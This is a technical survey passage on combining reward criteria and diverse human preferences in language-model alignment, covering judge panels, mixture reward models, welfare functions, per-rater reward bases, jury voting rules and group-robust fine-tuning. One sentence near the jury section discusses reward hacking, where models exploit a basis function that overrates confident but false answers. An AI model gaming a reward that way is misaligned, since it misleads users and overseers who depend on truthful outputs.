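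*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) used human ratings to compare a gate with fixed weights. The gate sets the weights of six small language models that all judge the same quality, so it weighs judges instead of criteria. Each judge gives a probability to every possible score, and the system raises these probabilities to the power of the judges' weights and multiplies them together, as in token-level steering. Over ten test settings, the gate's average rank correlation with human ratings was 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights and 0.341 for the best fixed weights. The gain over the best fixed weights was not statistically significant (95% interval −0.001 to 0.085), nor was the gain of 0.025 in an expanded set of 16 settings.

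One reason may be that the judges make similar mistakes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.78, and weighting can do little to correct shared errors. Adding a good judge can even make a panel less accurate. COMET, a specialised measure of translation quality, correlated with human ratings at 0.433 by itself, but adding it to a panel of three judges lowered the panel's correlation from 0.247 to 0.162.

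Other results with panels of judges are similarly modest. *VoirDire* (2026) reached 62.4% accuracy on human comparisons from MT-Bench with 20 judges, compared with 61.3% for the best competing method. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in responses, found that a majority vote of eight judges was less accurate than one judge trained on human preferences. *Who can we trust?* (2026) estimates judges' reliability from their own comparisons, without human labels. This can reduce noise, but agreement among judges is not evidence of how people trade one criterion against another.

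### Inferring hidden types of preference

ArmoRM needs ratings on named criteria, which are expensive to collect. MiCRo, by Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, needs only ordinary comparisons for its main training stage. It assumes that each comparison comes from one of K hidden types of preference, each with its own reward function. The probability that an annotator picks response a over b is

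P(a over b) = Σ f_k(x) × P_k(a over b)

Here f_k(x) is the weight of type k for prompt x, and P_k is the Bradley–Terry probability under that type's reward function. If two types with weights 0.7 and 0.3 would pick a with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2, the overall probability of picking a is 0.69. Training fits the reward functions and the weights together, with a penalty that keeps one type from getting nearly all the weight.

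Shen and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry model has an unavoidable error when the types disagree, and that the error grows with the disagreement. But part of this error comes from not knowing which type is choosing, so a mixture without that information has it too. For example, if a prompt has only two possible responses, a single model can match the overall probability of 0.69 exactly.

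MiCRo's second stage provides the missing information. It adds context, such as a user's statement that scientific rigour matters most, and retrains only the network that sets the weights. For each example, the target weights are

new weight_k ∝ old weight_k × P_k(observed choice)^(1/τ)

With τ = 1, this is Bayes' rule. If two types start with equal weights, and the observed choice has probability 0.8 under the first and 0.4 under the second, their new weights are 0.67 and 0.33. The network learns to produce such weights from the prompt and context, so it can also set them for new requests. Fifty examples per attribute were enough to get most of the gain.

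Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on two datasets with ratings for several attributes, such as clarity, humour and factual accuracy. They turned each attribute's ratings into comparisons and pooled them without attribute labels, so the hidden types in this test were criteria, not groups of people. On the dataset with nine attributes, average accuracy was 82.2% for MiCRo, 78.4% for a mixture with the same weights for every prompt, and 65.9% for a single reward model. On the dataset with five attributes, MiCRo scored 78.3% and the single model 76.3%.

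Much of the large gain on nine attributes depended on the training data. When both methods trained on about 700,000 general comparisons instead, MiCRo scored 81.1% and the single model 80.0%, although only MiCRo had the additional examples with context. The reward functions seem more useful than these scores indicate, because weighting them with 16 labelled test examples per attribute, rather than written context, reached 89.7%. Shen and colleagues warn that a hidden type may represent a harmful preference. They recommend checking each reward function on safety data and disabling any that favours unsafe responses.

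### Learning a decision maker's welfare function

The weights in a combination can also belong to people instead of criteria. Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, ask how to infer the way a decision maker balances people's interests. Their method takes the utility of each decision for every person affected, along with the decision maker's choices between pairs of decisions. It then looks for the welfare function that best explains the choices, within the family of weighted power means:

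M = (Σ w_i × u_i^p)^(1/p)

Here u_i is person i's utility and w_i is that person's weight. The exponent p determines how much inequality matters. At p = 1 the function is a weighted sum, as p approaches zero it becomes a weighted product, and as p approaches minus infinity it becomes the lowest utility. These familiar combining rules therefore differ only in p, and a decision maker's choices can show which value of p fits their preferences.

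Suppose one decision gives two equally weighted people utilities of 9 and 1, and another gives each of them 4. With p = 1, the unequal decision has a welfare of 5, which is higher than the equal decision's 4. With p = 0.5, its welfare is (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1)² = 4, so the two decisions tie. A decision maker who chooses the equal decision therefore has a p below 0.5, and further choices narrow the range of possible values for p.

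Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed grows only as log d if the weights are known and as d log d if they are unknown, where d is the number of people. Errors in the recorded choices increase the bound, making it four times as large if a quarter of the choices are wrong.

The tests used utility functions that earlier researchers had estimated for 18 people involved in a food-donation service. The decisions were simulated, so the true p and weights were known. More data and less noise brought the estimated weights closer to the true ones. Estimates of p from comparisons were less reliable when the true p was negative, perhaps because changing a negative p has little effect on the predicted choices. This makes it hard to tell how strongly a cautious decision maker protects the worst-off.

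Pardeshi and colleagues assume that the utilities are known, which for language models would require a reliable reward model for each person, with all rewards on a common scale. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes the reverse approach of Zhong and colleagues (2024), who learn each party's rewards from comparisons and then optimise a welfare function the developer has chosen. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review a broader effort to train voting rules and other collective decision procedures as neural networks. A developer can build some principles into the network's structure, such as ignoring voters' identities, and add others as penalties during training. An and Du warn that these soft constraints may fail without anyone noticing.

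### Why a good fit is not the same as fairness

Learning the combining rule from people's preferences does not by itself avoid the moral choice between combining rules. A learned rule can predict those preferences well and still aggregate them unfairly, because fit is measured by counting errors without regard to who bears them.

Suppose that 70% of raters care mainly about helpfulness and 30% mainly about harmlessness. The two groups agree on 60% of pairs, everyone answers consistently, and the data do not record who gave which answer. The most accurate rule is then to predict the majority's choice whenever the groups disagree. Its overall accuracy is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88%, the highest that any rule can reach without information about the raters. But it is right 100% of the time for the majority and only 60% of the time for the minority, because it is wrong for the minority on every pair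 where the groups disagree.

Even a reward model that correctly predicts a 70–30 split among annotators scores the majority's choice about 0.85 points higher, so a system that always returns the highest-scoring response follows the majority every time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes this amplification of majority views and proposes learning a set of reward functions whose disagreements match those among annotators.

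A regression fitted to ratings instead of comparisons averages the two groups' trade-offs. Suppose satisfaction is 0.9 × helpfulness + 0.1 × harmlessness for the 70% majority and 0.1 × helpfulness + 0.9 × harmlessness for the minority. If both groups rate the same responses, the fitted weights are 0.66 for helpfulness and 0.34 for harmlessness.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Majority | Minority | Fitted score |
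|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 9 | 2 | 8.3 | 2.7 | 6.62 |
| Cautious | 5 | 8 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 6.02 |

The fitted score averages all raters' satisfaction, so the system picks the direct answer. Fitting has thus applied the weighted-sum rule, although no one chose it. A prompt-based gate does not change this, because both groups get the same weights when they ask the same question.

One defence is that every rater counts equally and that it is fair for 70% to prevail over 30%. That may be a good argument, but it is an argument for majority rule or for maximising average satisfaction, and a good fit to the preference data does not support either. The argument also holds only if the raters represent the people the system serves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling labels from an unrepresentative group of contractors does not yield society's preferences.

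Fitting the rule to preference data also does not guarantee that it respects unanimous preferences. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a linear reward fitted to pooled comparisons can rank two responses in the opposite order from every annotator. This can happen because one set of coefficients has to fit all the comparisons, and misordering a pair on which everyone agrees can improve the fit on the rest.

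To support a claim of fairness, a developer first needs more than one comparison from each rater and a way to link them, though not the rater's name. With only one comparison per rater, an even split between two answers could mean that everyone is indifferent or that the population consists of two opposed camps. A second, similar comparison can distinguish these cases, because indifferent raters will often switch sides while members of the camps will not. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the mix of preference types. The developer can then report accuracy for each group, which in the first example would show that the overall 88% combines 100% for one group and 60% for the other.

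The developer also has to state a welfare rule, because more preference data would not settle which rule is right. Even if both groups' satisfaction were known exactly, a sum weighted by group size would pick the direct answer and the worst-case rule would pick the cautious one.

Some protections should not depend on how many raters value them. A minimum harmlessness score of 4 would exclude the direct answer however the raters voted. It would still work if the learned weight on harmlessness were close to zero, as it may be when few training prompts are dangerous. ArmoRM's length correction similarly overrides a pattern in the data. However, a minimum score works only if a 4 indicates the same level of risk for every prompt.

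## Learning individual raters' rewards and letting them vote

If a developer records which rater made each comparison, they can train a separate reward function for each rater instead of one for the whole pool. Each function can then rank the candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. One person can't supply enough comparisons to train a full reward model, so current methods build each rater's reward function from a few shared functions.

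### A few shared functions and a short list of weights

A reward basis is a set of K functions, φ₁ to φ_K, each of which gives every response a score. The reward for person i is a weighted sum of these scores:

r_i(y) = w_i1 × φ₁(y) + … + w_iK × φ_K(y)

Three 2025 papers proposed this design at about the same time: *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues), *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues). In each, one neural network computes all K scores from the response. The training data are ordinary comparisons, each labelled with a code for the rater. The Bradley–Terry formula turns each rater's own reward into the probability of each choice. Training then adjusts the network and everyone's weights together to make the recorded choices as likely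 as possible, so nobody has to name the criteria in advance.

Suppose training produces two functions that turn out to measure detail and warmth. A long, dry answer scores 2 for detail and 0 for warmth, and a short, friendly one scores 0 and 1.

| Rater | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | Reward, long answer | Reward, short answer | Chance of choosing the long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
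| Ana | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73% |
| Ben | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 27% |
| Chloe | −1 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 | 8% |

Chloe's negative weight means that extra detail makes an answer worse for her. Bose and colleagues require non-negative weights that sum to one, so their basis would need another function that rewards brevity. The other two teams allow negative weights.

Training can be unstable because it multiplies two sets of unknown numbers. Shenfeld and colleagues found that results varied much less between runs when they started training from a matrix factorisation of the raters' recorded choices and penalised large weights.

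### What a new rater costs

For a new rater, the developer keeps the functions fixed and fits only the K weights. This is a logistic regression, so it avoids the instability of the original training. K can be small. In a test with 40 answers per rater, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from more than six functions.

The system also needs fewer answers because it chooses its questions. After each answer, it finds the combination of weights it is least certain about and generates two responses that differ in that respect. Fifteen questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. On a dataset with simulated raters, responses personalised from ten answers beat unpersonalised ones 80.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% after five.

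In a test with 28 volunteers, the system learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons, then personalised GPT-4o's responses to 15 further prompts. The volunteers preferred the personalised version 67% of the time (95% interval 57% to 77%). The shared functions came entirely from simulated raters, but this result indicates that at least some of what they measured also mattered to people.

Two earlier designs represent a person differently. *PAL* (Chen, Rege et al., 2024) gives each person an ideal point in a space of responses and assumes the person prefers whichever response is closer to it. Each ideal point is a weighted average of a few shared prototypes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) notes that PAL stores weights only for people seen in training, so a newcomer's weights need fitting here too. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference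 Learning* (Poddar, Wan et al., 2024) introduces variational preference learning (VPL), in which a second network reads a few of a person's comparisons and outputs a short vector describing that person. The reward model takes this vector as input, so a newcomer requires no fitting.

Bose and colleagues compared the designs on real people's choices. The table gives the percentage of new raters' choices that each method predicted correctly.

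| Data | Single reward model | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM conversations, about 4 comparisons per new rater | 61.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 | 71.0 |
| Reddit summaries, 50 per new rater, 100 per training rater | 60.0 | 62.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| Reddit summaries, 50 per new rater, 150 per training rater | 64.3 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 66.7 |

Four either-or answers can separate people into at most 16 types, so the gain on PRISM, which has participants from 75 countries, is surprisingly large. On the Reddit data, LoRe's lead over a single reward model fell from 6.2 points to 2.4 when the training raters supplied more comparisons. Personalisation therefore helps real people, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

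### More raters or more answers

A developer with a fixed budget can ask a few raters many questions or many raters a few. Barreto and colleagues proved a bound that helps with this choice. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the gap between a model's average error on those comparisons and its error in the whole population is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

[g + √(g² + 18 × g × m × (A/n + B))] / (3m)

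Here g is log(2/δ), A is the average variance of the error within one rater's comparisons, and B is the variance between raters' average errors. Adding raters shrinks the whole bound, while adding comparisons per rater shrinks only the term with A.

For example, let δ = 0.05, A = 0.04 and B = 0.01, with errors on a scale from 0 to 1. The bound is 0.043 for 100 raters with 100 comparisons each, and would fall only to 0.042 if those raters made unlimited comparisons. Spreading the same 10,000 comparisons over 1,000 raters lowers it to 0.011. For that total, the bound is lowest when each rater makes one comparison, but one answer can't determine a person's weights, so the developer needs many raters and several answers from each. A similar bound applies to the model that training selects, with a larger g for more flexible models.

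The guarantee applies to the population from which the developer randomly drew the raters. It limits how far the training error can differ from the error on that population, but the error may still be large. It also gives a reason to avoid personalising when everyone agrees, since a model with individual weights can then be no more accurate than a single reward model and may need more data to do as well.

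Barreto and colleagues also tested whether the rater codes matter during training. They simulated raters who liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length. With ten comparisons from each new rater, their model predicted about 70% of choices correctly. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons did no better than leaving the model unchanged. So a developer who pools the comparisons and discards the codes can't expect to personalise the reward model later.

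### From fitted raters to a jury

Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses these individual rewards to choose one response on behalf of many people. The aim is to prevent value lock-in, in which a widely used model keeps applying the values of the time when its developers trained it. The system has three stages:

1. The developer learns a reward basis and a weight vector for each rater.
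2. For each request, a language model writes several candidate responses. A jury of the raters' reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. From time to time, new participants answer a small selection of the original questions. The developer keeps the basis fixed, fits the newcomers' weights and adds their models to the pool of jurors.

Voting on rankings avoids the need to put jurors' rewards on a common scale. Poddar and colleagues warn that the scale of learned rewards may vary widely between users, but doubling all of a juror's weights leaves that juror's ranking unchanged. However, the vote leaves out how strongly each juror feels, as Borda count does in ordinary training.

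### Three voting rules and three winners

Suppose that seven jurors rank four responses, P, Q, R and S, from best to worst:

| Number of jurors | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | P, S, R, Q |
| 3 | Q, R, P, S |
| 1 | R, Q, P, S |

Borda count gives a response three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. P wins with 13 points, ahead of R with 12, Q with 11 and S with 6.

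Under Copeland's rule, which counts head-to-head wins, R wins because it beats each of the others by four jurors to three.

Instant-runoff voting removes the response that the fewest jurors rank first, transfers those jurors' votes to their next choices, and repeats until one response has a majority. S has no first-place votes, so it is removed first. R has one, so it is removed next, and its vote transfers to Q, which then beats P four to three.

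Each result is defensible. P has the best average position, R would beat any single rival in a majority vote, and Q has strong first-choice support and beats P once the weaker options are removed.

### Why near-duplicates matter

In this example, every juror ranks S directly below P, as they might if S were a slightly clumsier paraphrase of P. Without S, the Borda scores are 8 for R, 7 for Q and 6 for P. Adding S moves P from last place to first, although no juror has changed their mind about P, Q or R. P gains a point from every juror because it always ranks above S, while Q and R gain a point only from the jurors who already preferred them to P. With or without S, Copeland's rule picks R and instant-runoff picks Q.

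This problem is likely when a language model writes the candidates. Halpern and colleagues explain that a model's responses tend to cluster around a few answers, each of which can appear in many wordings. The number of wordings depends on how the developer samples and filters responses, so under Borda count those choices can decide the vote.

Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff because it satisfies independence of clones, which means that adding a copy of an answer that appears next to the original in every ranking doesn't change which answer wins. Copeland's rule doesn't guarantee this, because copies can change how many contests each answer wins when majorities form a cycle (P beats Q, Q beats R and R beats P).

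Near-duplicates are harder to handle than exact copies because a juror can rank another response between them. Suppose that three of five jurors prefer X to Y, so X wins. The language model then adds X′, a variant of X. Two of X's supporters rank X′ first and X second, while the third ranks X first, then Y, then X′. The other two jurors rank Y first. X now has only one first-place vote, so instant-runoff voting eliminates it. That juror's vote passes to Y, and Y beats X′ by three to two.

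*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) sets a stricter requirement for reward learning, which is that adding near-duplicate responses should barely change the learned rewards. Standard Bradley–Terry training does not meet it. Halpern and colleagues propose giving less weight during training to responses that are similar to many others. The developer still has to choose how to measure the distance between two responses, which determines what counts as a duplicate. A jury's operator must make the same choice when removing duplicates before a vote.

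### Juries from three centuries

Freedman tested the jury and the refitting of weights on simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The experiment did not learn a basis. It used six moral foundations from a psychological questionnaire instead: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights of each group by hand:

| Century | Groups | Typical weight on equality | Typical weight on purity |
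|---|---|---|---|
| 16th | 75% traditionalists, 25% reformists | −1.0 and −0.3 | 1.2 and 0.3 |
| 20th | 50% traditionalists, 50% liberals | −0.2 and 0.8 | 0.6 and −0.2 |
| 21st | 70% progressives, 30% conservatives | 1.2 and 0.0 | −0.6 and 0.7 |

Each simulated rater made 20 comparisons, from which the system estimated six weights. On new questions, the estimated rewards put 86% to 91% of response pairs in the same order as the true rewards.

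Juries of 30 then voted on ten responses to each of three questions, about women's rights, marriage and the punishment of witches. Freedman drew each type of jury 200 times and recorded which response won most often under each of the three rules above and under plurality, which picks the response that the most jurors rank first.

When all the jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases. With ten jurors from each century, they agreed on only one of three questions. On whether women should have the same rights as men, plurality and instant-runoff most often picked a response that rejected equal rights on religious grounds, while Borda count and Copeland's rule picked one that favored gradually extending the vote to women. On marriage, plurality and instant-runoff picked a response in which the husband governs the household as a king governs a realm, while Borda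 count and Copeland's rule picked a milder version in which he listens before deciding.

This is probably because traditionalists from the two earlier centuries made up about 12 or 13 of the 30 jurors, the largest bloc with similar first choices. Plurality and instant-runoff favor such a bloc, while Borda count and Copeland's rule also count the lower rankings, where compromises do well. Chance also affected the results. On marriage, instant-runoff's most frequent winner won in only 41% of the 200 draws.

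The experiment shows that the voting rule can decide the outcome when a jury is diverse, but three questions are too few to show how often it does. Freedman acknowledges that the single-century juries' choices largely follow from the weights set by hand. One of those choices is also hard to believe, because under every rule the 20th-century juries most often voted for the state to punish witches. The jurors consist of six moral weights and have no factual beliefs, so their votes can't reflect an obvious reason to oppose this, which is that witchcraft isn't real.

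### How far the jury can lag behind

To keep the jury current, Freedman proposes recruiting N new raters in every period and discarding jurors after ω periods. The jury's tracking error is the average distance by which its weight vectors would have to move to match those of the current population, after rescaling every vector to length one. Freedman proves that

tracking error ≤ estimation error + sampling error + (ω − 1) × δ / 2

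Estimation error is the average distance between a juror's fitted and true weights. Sampling error arises because a finite jury does not perfectly represent the populations its members came from. In the last term, which measures staleness, δ is the most the population's values can move in one period. The average juror joined (ω − 1)/2 periods ago, so with δ = 0.02 and a window of ω = 11 periods, staleness adds at most 0.1.

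A longer window gives a larger jury and less sampling error, but more staleness. With six basis functions, Freedman expects the sampling error to shrink roughly as the fifth root of the number of jurors, so halving it could take about 32 times as many. The theorem also doesn't directly cover decisions. When the vote is close, a jury that closely matches the population can still elect a different response than the population would.

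### What the jury saves

A shared basis reduces the computation needed for scoring. With ten candidates and 30 jurors, separate reward models would need 300 passes through a neural network. With a shared basis, the network processes each candidate once, for ten passes in total, and computing the jurors' rewards takes only 1,800 multiplications (10 × 30 × 6). Each new juror adds only six numbers, and the language model stays the same.

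The language model must still write ten complete responses to every request, as in best-of-10, and the jury can choose only among those ten. Independent samples may also be too similar to offer a meaningful choice. Freedman's experiment instead had a language model write responses that took specified positions on the six foundations.

To reduce the computation needed for generation, an operator could use the jurors' rewards during block search. One value function per basis function is enough to score unfinished text for every juror, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. For token-level steering, Bose and colleagues point to methods such as MOD, with which an operator could tune one language model per basis function and combine the models using a person's weights.

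Averaging the jurors' rewards would simplify this steering, because the average is a reward with a single weight vector. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, that vector is 0.17 for detail and 1.17 for warmth. But this replaces the vote with an equal-weight sum, which again depends on the scale of each person's reward. Voting on every block would still use the jurors' rankings, but the winning blocks may not form the response that the jury would have elected by voting on whole responses.

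The jury could also supply preferences for training. The share of jurors who prefer one response to another is an easily computed estimate of what the population prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which uses such preferences directly to train a model whose responses do as well as possible in head-to-head comparisons against the strongest rival model. After training, the model would need to sample only one response per prompt. Freedman tested only votes on finished responses and none of these options.

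### Objections to fixed bases and simulated jurors

Refitting the weights can't add a value that the basis doesn't measure. Suppose future raters care whether an answer admits uncertainty, but the basis measures only detail and warmth. Two answers that differ only in whether they admit uncertainty then get identical scores from every possible juror. Freedman's theorem doesn't count this error, because it defines a person's true weights as the best approximation within the basis. The experiment couldn't reveal it either, because the simulated raters valued only the six foundations. The guarantee of Barreto and colleagues doesn't help, because future raters don't come from the population that supplied the training data. A developer can at least check how well the refitted models predict newcomers' comparisons that were held out of the fitting. If accuracy falls from one period to the next,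 the basis needs retraining.

Small minorities face a similar problem today. A reward function that matters only to 1% of raters can improve predictions only for that 1%, so when K is limited, training favours functions that capture differences between larger groups. Choosing K by average accuracy, as in the test that settled on six functions, has the same bias. Even if the basis captures a minority's values, a random jury may include nobody from that minority. Dropping the rater codes and fitting a set of reward functions to the overall disagreement doesn't solve this. Shapira, Xiong and Singh report in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that a developer can remove extreme outliers from such a set and still match the observed disagreement, so a good match does not prove that the set includes every minority.

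Freedman also suggests that a diverse jury may resist reward hacking, because a response has to score well on many reward models at once. But the jurors share their basis functions, so if one function overrates confident but false answers, every juror with a positive weight on it overrates them too.

The evidence is better for the individual reward models than for the jury. Bose and colleagues predicted real people's choices, and Shenfeld and colleagues' volunteers preferred the personalised responses. Freedman's jurors were all simulated, so the study can't show whether real people would accept the result when models vote on their behalf. Researchers could test this directly by asking participants to rank the candidates themselves, then comparing the result of their votes with the result of their fitted models' votes.

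## Fine-tuning a model to one fixed compromise

Fine-tuning avoids repeating a search or a vote for every answer. The developer chooses a combining rule and trains the model to give responses that do well under it. The model then generates each answer in one pass, but every user gets the same compromise. In tests by Son and colleagues, every fine-tuned model was as fast as the reference model and ten times as fast as their block search, RMOD.

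### Reinforcement learning on a combined reward

Many developers use group relative policy optimisation, in which "group" means a set of responses to one prompt, not a set of people. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model samples several responses to a prompt.
2. The trainer scores each response on every criterion and combines the scores, usually as a weighted sum.
3. It subtracts the average combined reward of the responses and divides by the standard deviation. The result is each response's credit.
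4. It makes the tokens of responses with positive credit more likely and those of responses with negative credit less likely, within a limit on how far one step can go.

Normalising the sum in this way can almost hide a criterion that has a small range. Liu and colleagues trained models to use software tools with a correctness reward from −3 to 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Suppose that the model samples four responses:

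| Correctness | Format | Sum | Credit, sum normalised | Credit, each reward normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.73 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.71 | 0 |
| −3 | 1 | −2 | −0.71 | 0 |
| −3 | 0 | −3 | −1.00 | −1.73 |

When the trainer normalises the sum of the rewards, correct format adds only about 0.3 to a response's credit, while correctness adds 1.7. When it normalises each reward before adding them, as Liu and colleagues do in GDPO, both add 1.73. The weights then work as intended, but equal weights may not be what the developer wants, because a correct answer in the wrong format now gets the same credit as a wrong answer in the right format.

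The opposite problem occurs when criteria conflict. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that rewards moving in opposite directions can shrink the standard deviation of their sum, so that normalising the sum amplifies noise. For example, if two responses score (1, 0) and (0, 1.01), their sums differ by only 0.01, but normalising the sums gives them credits of −0.71 and 0.71. Normalising each reward before adding them gives both responses a credit of zero.

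*BalCapRL* (2026) argues that normalising each reward preserves trade-offs that a sum conceals, because responses with equal sums can get different credit. For any one set of responses, however, the result is still a weighted sum, with each weight divided by the standard deviation of its reward, so it can still produce ties and doesn't protect the lowest score. Liu and colleagues state that GDPO gives non-zero credit to three responses that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, but with equal weights the normalised rewards cancel exactly.

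Overlapping criteria also retain extra influence. With equal weights, the formula in Olaleye and colleagues implies that a normalised reward's covariance with the total reward is 1 plus the sum of its correlations with the other rewards. If two of three rewards have a correlation of 0.8 with each other and the third is independent of both, their covariances with the total are 1.8, 1.8 and 1.

Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using GDPO instead of normalising the sum raised average accuracy at using tools from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. Omitting the division by the standard deviation did not work, because the model then never learned the format.

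Training for both accuracy and length still reduced accuracy in some cases. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, another model of the same size originally got 29.8% of answers right but exceeded a 4,000-token limit 91.5% of the time. Training with a normalised sum of the two rewards reduced these figures to 23.1% and 10.8%. GDPO reduced them to 29.4% and 6.5%, roughly preserving the original accuracy. Two larger models lost accuracy on AIME with both methods. All these rewards are easy to check by program, so the results may not apply to criteria such as harmlessness.

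### Product and worst-case rewards

A developer can also train on a reward that multiplies scores instead of adding them, as *GTAlign* does with a user score and a model score. Half of the user's score is answer quality, and the rest rewards short responses and short reasoning. The model's score combines answer quality, length, and how well the model's reasoning follows a prescribed format. If the user's score is 0.3 and the model's is 0.6, a small gain in the user's score raises the reward twice as much as an equal gain in the model's.

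Training on the product gave a higher user's score than training on an equal-weight sum on all four test sets. On mathematics, the user's score was 0.417 instead of 0.292, while the model's score was slightly lower, at 0.611 instead of 0.626. The combined measure also improved on every set, as expected, since it was the training reward. Human raters preferred the final model to the original one and to one trained only on example answers, but they didn't rate the model trained on the sum, so their ratings don't show that the product was responsible. Neither score represents a group of people, and both include answer quality, so this was a mild test of how a product handles conflict.

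Son and colleagues describe a worst-case version of group relative policy optimisation. For each prompt, the trainer finds the criterion with the lowest average score over the sampled responses and uses only that criterion's reward.

### Preference optimisation on combined labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a fixed set of comparisons, without sampling new responses or training a separate reward model. It starts from the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective and solves for the reward:

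r(y) = β × log(q(y)/p(y)) + β × log Z

Here q is the model in training and p is the reference model. Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference between two rewards. For a preferred response a and a rejected response b, the loss is

loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−β × h))), where h = log(q(a)/p(a)) − log(q(b)/p(b))

At the start, q equals p, so h is 0 and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 when h reaches 10.

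To apply DPO to several criteria, the developer combines the scores before labelling the pairs. Son and colleagues generated four responses to each prompt, scored them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled the response with the higher average as preferred. If one response scores 2.0 for helpfulness and −1.0 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.5, the averages are 0.50 and 0.45, so the first is labelled as preferred. The label doesn't record how narrow the lead was or that the preferred response was much less harmless.

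### Training for the worst-served group

Pooling labels from different groups of people favours the majority. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on the distance between the parameters of a pooled reward model and those that would fit one group. The bound is proportional to how distinctive the group's preferences are, multiplied by the share of the population outside the group. For equally distinctive preferences, it is nine times as large for a 10% minority as for a 90% majority. In an experiment with film reviews, most simulated raters wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted concise text. Training on the pooled reward made the text very positive but not concise.

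Their method has four steps:

1. Assign each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the comparisons of its own raters, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Find the group with the lowest average reward, after subtracting the KL penalty.
4. Use reinforcement learning to improve the language model for that group, then return to step 3.

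The developer doesn't need to know the groups in advance, but does need to know which comparisons came from the same rater.

Also in 2024, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the worst-case rule directly to DPO. Their method needs known groups but no reward models. If L_g is the average DPO loss on the comparisons from group g, the method minimises the largest of these losses:

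minimise over q, maximise over α: Σ α_g × L_g(q)

The group weights α are non-negative and sum to one. At each step, the trainer draws one comparison at random from all N in the dataset. If it comes from group g, which has N_g comparisons, the trainer updates that group's weight:

new α_g = α_g × exp(η × loss × N/N_g)

The number η is a step size. The trainer rescales the weights to sum to one, then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on that comparison, multiplying the adjustment by α_g × N/N_g.

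Suppose group A has 800 comparisons, group B has 200 and η is 0.1. The trainer first draws a comparison from A with a loss of 0.4, which multiplies A's weight by exp(0.05), or 1.05. It then draws one from B with a loss of 0.9, which multiplies B's weight by exp(0.45), or 1.57.

| | Weight of A | Weight of B | Multiplier on the model's adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 | |
| After the comparison from A | 0.512 | 0.488 | 0.64 |
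| After the comparison from B | 0.401 | 0.599 | 2.99 |

The trainer draws from B a quarter as often as from A, but the factor N/N_g makes each of B's comparisons count four times as much. Over many steps, the weights therefore depend on the groups' average losses and not on their sizes.

A group's loss can be high even when the model doesn't neglect the group. If the group's members choose almost at random, no model can predict their choices, and the group's loss will stay near 0.69. The update would keep moving weight towards this group even though more training could not help it.

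Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name to each prompt, so the model can learn a different answer for each group. The method therefore distributes training effort fairly rather than finding one answer for everyone. They prove that applying the worst-case rule to the ordinary reward objective then changes nothing, because the model can give each group its own best answer. A developer who wants a single compromise has to leave out the group's name.

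Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a 2-billion-parameter model and a variant of DPO with a squared loss. The method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap in losses between countries. Training gave more weight to the two countries whose preferences the model had initially predicted worst. But the preferred answer in each training pair was the country's most popular one, so minority opinions within a country had no influence. They acknowledge that the method has little advantage when groups are similar in size and difficulty, and that helping the worst-served group often lowers average performance.

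### Weighting groups by past alignment

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, base each group's weight on how well the model has matched its preferences so far. Each group keeps its data private and sends only reward scores to a central server. If h_g is group g's past alignment score, its weight is proportional to exp((1 − h_g)/0.1), and the combined reward is

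log(average of exp(α_g × r_g))

Two groups with past scores of 0.9 and 0.8 get weights of 0.27 and 0.73. If their current rewards are 0.9 and 0.3, a small gain for the second group, which is behind, raises the combined reward about 2.7 times as much as an equal gain for the first.

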